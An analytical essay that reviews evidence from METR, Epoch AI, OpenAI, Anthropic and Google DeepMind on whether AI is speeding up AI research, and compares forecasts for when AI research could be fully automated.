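If AI helps researchers get more done, the models they build should be improving faster. METR looked for this inside Anthropic in the second half of 2026 and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version, and the data from other companies are harder to interpret.

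### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how fast a leading AI company is progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

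Anthropic's models have been improving faster on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, their scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges that overall progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

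The result depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models the hardest to measure.

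The data could also show a single jump instead of a steeper trend, because Claude Mythos Preview scored so far above earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model may have used more compute than the trend would predict, since leaked information described a new tier of models larger than Opus. In that case, progress might return to a slower pace with later models. The paper also says Anthropic may optimise for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

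Newer models make a single jump less plausible as the explanation. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and thinks a jump can no longer be the full explanation. A jump combined with a steeper trend is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matches METR's graph quite well.

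On either description, the pace rose and then stayed roughly constant. AECI has recently climbed by about 29 points a year, up from about 15 before October 2025. A year of data is too little to tell whether the pace is still increasing, as a self-sustaining acceleration would require.

Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

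METR disclosed some other problems. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. However, Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

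Anthropic's estimates were moving in the same direction. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

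A twofold speed-up matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. METR says in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed it already.

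### An earlier acceleration

AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite on a particular date, predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics benchmarks.

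A pair of straight lines fit all three best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. They first appeared in 2024, when AI did much less of the research than it does now, so a new training method is a more likely cause of the acceleration than automated researchers. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of reasoning from those of more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, which were introduced over the same months.

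On the fourth measure, which comes from WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. The measure also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

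METR's comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, includes models from before and after this shift. Some of the later acceleration at Anthropic could therefore come from reasoning methods that took time to produce results. METR lists unusually slow earlier progress as one reason its estimate might be too high.

### How much of the credit belongs to AI?

METR guesses AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to be the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the faster pace now, not to the whole period since October 2025.

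Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the rest of METR's reasons for thinking that AI is mostly responsible. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. The 80% figure is therefore the judgement of people who saw a lot of confidential evidence, and outsiders cannot reproduce it.

AI would have to produce this effect mainly by helping people, because METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Cotra estimates that AI would have to give researchers an uplift of roughly ten to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve. But Kwa's central estimate, based on code from the second quarter of 2026, was only 2.5, which would make overall progress about 1.4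 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule. Either uplift rose very quickly over the summer or something besides AI contributed.

Tadepalli's candidate is experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. The argument uses Greenblatt's rule:

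pace of algorithmic progress ∝ (K × labour)^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here K is researcher uplift. Under this rule, the benefit of one more unit of compute is proportional to (K × labour / compute)^0.55. When K rises, each extra chip becomes more valuable, and adding chips remains worthwhile until compute has also grown K-fold. Algorithmic progress then becomes K times as fast, with a factor of K^0.55 from AI and K^0.45 from the extra compute.

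AI therefore gets 55% of their joint contribution and compute gets 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, which reduces AI's share to 44%, gives compute 36%, and still leaves 20% for other causes.

This would also resolve the conflict over uplift. If research compute had grown to 2.5 times its earlier trend and uplift were also 2.5, algorithms would improve 2.5 times as fast. Overall progress would then be twice as fast if algorithms account for two-thirds of it, as Greenblatt assumes. That would not require a tenfold uplift, at least before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

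The evidence that Anthropic added this much research compute is indirect. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a different use of chips. METR also did not expect a significant shortage of experimental compute in the next twelve months, and Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can buy or reassign more. Employees told METR that they could now test many more ideas at once, and one said that compute now held them back instead of code.

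Tadepalli considers several reasons AI's share could be higher. Chips may get more expensive as a company buys more of them, or the company may have to take them from training and serving customers. For AI to get 80% of the joint contribution, the cost of an extra unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute. Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its chips, but for that to explain such a high share, it must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be shocked if it had been that slow, because leading companies pay close attention to how they allocate compute.

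The labour exponent could also be higher than 0.55, but OpenAI's spending suggests that it is lower. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third for labour, the same reasoning would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to about 27%.

Davidson disagrees about the facts, writing that growth in labour has accelerated at Anthropic but growth in compute has not. The public evidence supports the claim about compute only for training compute. The two sides may also be counting differently. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra chips, because they became worth having only once AI could write the code for more experiments. That is a reasonable way to explain what started the acceleration, but it is misleading about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, since the extra compute would then be unavailable.

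The table shows how much AI alone would have sped up progress at Anthropic if other inputs had stayed on their earlier trends. It applies the two shares on a logarithmic scale to several of METR's estimates.

| METR's estimate of the pace | AI alone, with 80% of the credit | AI alone, with 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
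| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The choice of models to include matters about as much as the dispute over compute. Mowshowitz reports that before the assessment, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Three of the combinations with smaller speed-ups in the table fall close to that range.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its computing power. A record of research compute from before October 2025 until now would show whether it grew in step with uplift, which could settle the part of the question about compute.

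### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. A model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next in a text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

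OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.156 means the probability a model typically gives to the correct token rises by about 17%. At these rates, loss now falls more in eight months than it did from 2022 to early 2026.

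Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note that standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a fixed percentage of the remaining avoidable loss, so each successive increase reduces the loss by a smaller absolute amount.

For loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute would have to grow seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If it had been growing tenfold a year, it would now be growing ten-million-fold a year, which is not credible. If effective compute in the models OpenAI released had grown only 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be about 17-fold a year. The most likely explanation therefore includes unusually slow progress before 2026 as well as fast progress since.

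Individual models fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. Over that period, OpenAI improved its models mainly through post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Compute could explain a large part of the change if OpenAI caught up by training much bigger models. *gw's Shortform*, by the forum user gw (2026), argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, by which time it would have had plenty of unused computing power. Five or six months passed between the model at the start of the steep decline and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for more than one increase in scale.

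Ordinary human research could explain more of it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around the start of the decline as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If algorithms improved steadily but OpenAI adopted the improvements all together, loss would drop suddenly even if the pace of discovery hadn't changed. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation. That seems right, because it needs no new cause and fits what the company has said.

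Better training data might also have lowered the loss. The test consists entirely of code, so training on more or cleaner code could improve a model's result without improving the model as much at anything else. Raschka mentions the proportion of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that bring gains.

Some of the pattern may come from how loss is measured. The later models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If each token now covers more text, it is harder to predict, so a new model can have a higher loss per token than an equally good old one. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, which would hide some of the progress made before 2026. Toby Ord also wondered whether the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change, and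 a token change around GPT-4o could hardly produce a break in 2026 by itself.

AI researchers may still have contributed, but the data can't show that they did, because OpenAI did not publish each model's training compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. If loss fell faster even at equal compute, that would point to better algorithms or data. Finding out who was responsible for better algorithms would take more information.

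Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At the old pace of about 15 points a year, that 22-point gain would have taken about a year and a half.

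OpenAI's loss has departed from its trend, but its models' ECI scores have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output tokens. If so, a large improvement in the base model need not produce an equally large improvement in what the finished model can do.

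Anthropic has since released its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss has fallen over time at both companies, but their levels aren't comparable because loss depends on the test data and on how each company divides text into tokens.

### Google DeepMind finds no speed-up

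Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more compute and organisational investment.

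Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview at the end of November that recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two statements don't necessarily conflict. As ideas get harder to find, keeping a steady pace takes more research effort, and AI may be supplying much of that extra effort. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without having raised the pace. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, while the later remark came without figures.

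If Google DeepMind's pace was steady while Anthropic's doubled, how much AI helps may depend on how a company uses it. Anthropic may instead have been catching up after a slow period, as OpenAI probably was in pretraining. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits a mix of steady and accelerating companies better than 1.9 does.

Industry-wide figures can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to account for a larger share of the revenue.

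### Does the loop already sustain itself?

Progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. Computing power and human staff are still growing, and if they stopped, the pace might fall back. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close the loop is to sustaining an acceleration by itself. In simplified notation, their condition for fixed computing power and human labour is

d + m × p > 1

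The first factor, d, is the percentage by which the discovery of improvements rises when algorithms are 1% more efficient and researchers' ability is unchanged. It equals 1 − β in the earlier notation, and is below 1 if ideas are getting harder to find. The other two factors, m and p, describe the feedback loop through AI. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by m%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the discovery of improvements by p%. To make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, m × p must be greater than β.

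To apply this, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI. They count points instead of percentages because ECI scores have no natural zero. They find that each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

Suppose, for illustration, that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds four ECI points and that each doubling takes 1.75 times as much research as the last. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, four points make research 1.15⁴, or about 1.75, times as productive, which is just enough to keep the pace constant. If each point raises it by only 9%, four points make research 1.41 times as productive, so each doubling takes about 24% longer than the one before and progress slows.

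The 9% figure is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared, based on the uplift engineers report. For example, a fourfold uplift over 16 points works out at 9% a point. On this estimate, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been rising recently, and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

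They stress that both the data and the model behind this comparison are very uncertain. Self-reported uplift tends to be too high. To the extent that the 9% measures what people get done, it also overstates the effect on research itself, because under Greenblatt's rule a 9% increase in uplift makes algorithmic progress only about 5% faster. Both biases suggest the loop is further from the threshold than it looks.

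Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September, before METR's assessment, and the newer figures don't clearly show a stronger return. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about four in March and about twelve by early November. If capability rose at 29 points a year, it gained about 18 points between those reports, and the threefold increase in uplift implies a return of only about 6% a point. If capability rose by only eight points, the return would be 15%. Mythos Preview was already well above the trend in March, so the real gain may have been smaller than 18 points. Informal impressions from different groups of people aren't enough to tell which return is closer to the truth.

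### Davidson's update

Davidson considers what METR's assessment implies for each step of the loop, and he changes his view most on the first, from higher ECI scores to more research labour. A moderate rise in the ECI seems to have brought a large increase in quality-adjusted labour, so he thinks this step is much stronger than he did before.

The second step is from more labour to more research effort. Davidson argues that AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast. In a CES model with equal weights for labour and compute, that is impossible on fixed compute if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, because research effort can at most double. An elasticity of 0.7 is consistent with the doubling,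 because it lets effort increase about fivefold. Davidson agrees that compute could still become a bottleneck later, and considers that the most plausible version of the objection.

This inference depends on the claim that labour caused the doubled pace. If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew along with uplift, the doubling is little evidence of what labour could do alone, and even an elasticity of 0.5 remains possible.

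Davidson changes his mind least about the third step, from more research effort to higher ECI scores. Reinforcement learning seems to have made progress easier for a while, so a given increase in effort brought more progress than he expected. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must conclude that at least one step is stronger than they thought, and that those who doubt AI's contribution should raise their estimate of this last one. But extra research compute could also explain the faster progress, because a company can buy it without any step of the loop being stronger than people thought.

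Davidson concludes the assessment is strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, which he still considers uncertain. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

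## When will AI research be fully automated?

The simplest way to forecast full automation is to choose a measure of progress, decide what level AI would have to reach to do the research alone, and extend the current trend to that level. A timeline model adds a feedback effect, in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up progress towards AI that can do all of it. Full automation then comes sooner than the current trend suggests.

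A simple calculation shows how much sooner. Suppose full automation is four years away at the pace people would keep up without AI. AI now multiplies that pace by s₀, and the multiple rises by a steady percentage with each step of the way until it reaches s₁ at full automation. Then

time = 4 years × (1/s₀ − 1/s₁) / ln(s₁/s₀)

The table starts from 1.3 and 1.7, the two estimates of what AI alone contributes at Anthropic.

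| AI's speed-up of overall progress | 1.3 today | 1.7 today |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 37 months | 28 months |
| Rises to 3 by full automation | 25 months | 22 months |
| Rises to 10 by full automation | 16 months | 13 months |

If AI's help keeps growing, full automation comes between half a year and almost two years earlier than if that help stays at today's level. Today's speed-up matters less if the later one is large. The difference between a starting speed-up of 1.3 and one of 1.7 shrinks from nine months in the top row to less than three in the bottom row. These figures rest on an assumed value for the remaining distance to full automation, which is usually the most uncertain input in real forecasts.

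### The AI Futures Model

The best-known timeline model comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group published the model in December 2025 and has revised it several times since. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence in 2027.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the model's first milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone most closely matches full automation, but AI could reach it while still being worse than people at some tasks, if it compensated on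 others. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually everything, comes later.

The original version used the time horizon to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. A forecaster chose the length of the tasks the AI would have to complete 80% of the time, and how quickly the horizon was doubling. In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened the required task length from three years of human work to one year, and the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

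Suppose AI starts with an 80% horizon of one hour, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year task then requires between 12 and 13 doublings, which take almost six years at the old rate. Reaching a one-year task requires 11 doublings, which take just under four years at the new rate. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

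The result also depends on whether every doubling takes equally long. If each took 10% less time than the one before, the 11 doublings would take about two and a half years instead of four. If each took 10% longer, they would take about six and a half. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model because changing this assumption can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR's alternative has eight.

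In August 2026, partly for this reason, the forecasters added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume the amount above 1 grows exponentially.

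Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2 in August, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months, after a correction for Claude Mythos Preview's unusually high capability. At that rate, the date would be November 2027.

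The full model replaces this steady growth with a simulation of AI research. Human programmers and AI agents supply coding labour, which together with experimental compute determines how many experiments a company can run. How much it learns from each experiment depends on research taste, or judgement about what to try and what to conclude from it. The research makes algorithms more efficient. Better algorithms and larger training runs produce more capable AI, which then takes over more of the coding and improves the company's research taste.

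Until the Automated Coder arrives, AI speeds up AI research mostly through coding. Progress from there to the Superhuman AI Researcher depends more on research taste. Lifland estimates that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's, so improving AI's taste could speed up research a lot even without more experiments.

The model also allows for slower growth in chips and human staff later on. If AI hasn't automated research by then, each further year brings less progress, so the later dates are widely spread. AI Futures Project gives this as one reason evidence for longer timelines might make its forecasts less certain.

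### The November 2026 forecasts

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues updated their forecasts less than three months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

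They reached these forecasts by comparing several methods:

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste | The recent pace continues without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating self-reported uplift | Uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's automation of research tasks | The trend continues without further acceleration | Late 2027 |
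| Extrapolating uplift per ECI point | Each point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, matched to METR's findings | Automation speeds up progress further | February 2027 |

The February date comes from runs of the full model that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. It is five to seven months earlier than the date from the first method, which uses a simplified version of the model without further feedback. But the matched runs also tend to start with better AI, so the feedback accounts for only part of the difference. In the median run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

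This result depends heavily on an estimate by Lifland and colleagues, based on METR's findings, that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. Either the model underestimated the speed-up or the estimate is too high, and selecting the runs that match the estimate assumes that the estimate is right. With Tadepalli's split of the credit, the speed-up is only about 1.3.

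The forecasters looked for what the model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they required runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well, the dates were later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those runs than in most runs that matched only the November figure.

The extrapolation of Anthropic's task data is less sensitive to the dispute over credit, but its result depends on the curve chosen. A straight line through AI's 1% share of the work in March and 26% share in August reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, reaches 99% in about April 2027. If people's share of the work instead keeps falling by the same percentage each month, it would fall to 1% in late 2032.

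Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, gets a result close to the straight line. Mowshowitz quotes his estimate that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Five months of data is too little to tell which curve is right. The last tasks may also be much harder than the first, which would make the slower curve more accurate.

Wider comparisons with *AI 2027* have given later dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI's measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Although progress is slower than in the scenario overall, the 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of it, and this measure matters most for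 the feedback.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same assessment. By her naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Cotra starts from the doubled pace of overall progress at Anthropic, which implies that algorithms are improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so research labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or 4- to 9-fold.

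Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Human staff are growing at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the uplift at about tenfold. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every one that passes outside, which is far more useful than giving each of them a team of ten.

The extrapolation requires AI to keep making researchers more productive as it improves, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose that 15 ECI points, which used to take a year, now take six months. If the pace doubles again with every 15 points, the next 15 take three months and the 15 after that take six weeks, so all 45 points take ten and a half months. If the pace rises by only 20% with every 15 points, 45 points take about 15 months, compared with 18 months without further acceleration.

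The public data on Anthropic's models are compatible with compounding but don't show it. The estimate of a tenfold uplift is too high if Tadepalli is right about the extra research compute.

Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, says the tenfold figure is very uncertain and could plausibly be much higher or lower. Her argument is best read as a warning about how little time there would be if AI's contribution kept compounding. That warning is serious even if continued compounding has only a modest chance of happening.

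### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

Many forecasts still start from the time horizon, but the tests used to measure it are becoming too easy for the newest models. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Soon afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

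The interval is so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks, so the estimate depends on a few long ones. The times a skilled person would need for these are often guesses. METR (2026) had already enlarged its set of tasks in January, but the set still included relatively few that the latest models could not do.

Demanding a higher success rate doesn't solve the problem. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to measure reliably how long people take to do them.

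Kinniment and colleagues reported in METR's November 2026 capability update that AI was still improving exponentially at some tasks that a computer can check. It did worse on tasks that require judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where it fell short of people.

AI is also improving at judgement, but the pace is hard to measure. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such grades are hard to convert into a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

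The trend on METR's older tasks is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error that large moves a forecast by only about five months. The doubling time could also be biased if METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. It isn't possible to tell from the public data whether this happened.

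The choice of tasks makes a bigger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam finds a much larger gap on real work. He compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results and the models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

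If the gap stayed at 33-fold, AI would reach any given horizon on real work five doublings after reaching it on METR's tasks, or 20 months later at four months per doubling. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay. Redwood Research thinks the gap between METR's tasks and company tasks is not growing rapidly. This disagreement matters more for the date of full automation than the newest model's exact horizon does, because it concerns how quickly AI is improving at the work it would have to take over.

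### What other experts expect

Researchers who agree that AI could automate their work still disagree about when. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

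Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs complete research projects. They did not agree on how long this would take. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

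The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Seven participants came from a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration at Anthropic. At the time, some participants said AI could do software tasks of one to two hours, and they expected later systems to handle research projects of 40 hours or more.

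The interviews also suggest that outsiders may find it harder to judge when full automation is near. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to use AI that can speed up research only internally, and four expected them to release it publicly. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on what governments did. The most common reason given for secrecy was that a released model would help competitors.

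More recent forecasts still differ by more than a decade:

| Source | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's eight-parameter model | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
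| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. But proofs are easy to check, so progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about the tasks likely to be automated last.

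In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's assessment, while others should have changed their minds months earlier.

Erdil's median is 2040, but he also gives a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029. His research with Besiroglu and Ho suggests that experiments might remain the bottleneck. If they do, AI could take over most research tasks without speeding up the search for ways to automate the rest.

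Recent experience counts against the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts also expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for six months ahead typically took six to 18 months.

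These forecasts covered existing trends over a short period, so they are a weak test of predictions about full automation. Longer forecasts have also moved in both directions. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2031. By November it was 2035, and it then moved earlier again in light of evidence from 2026.

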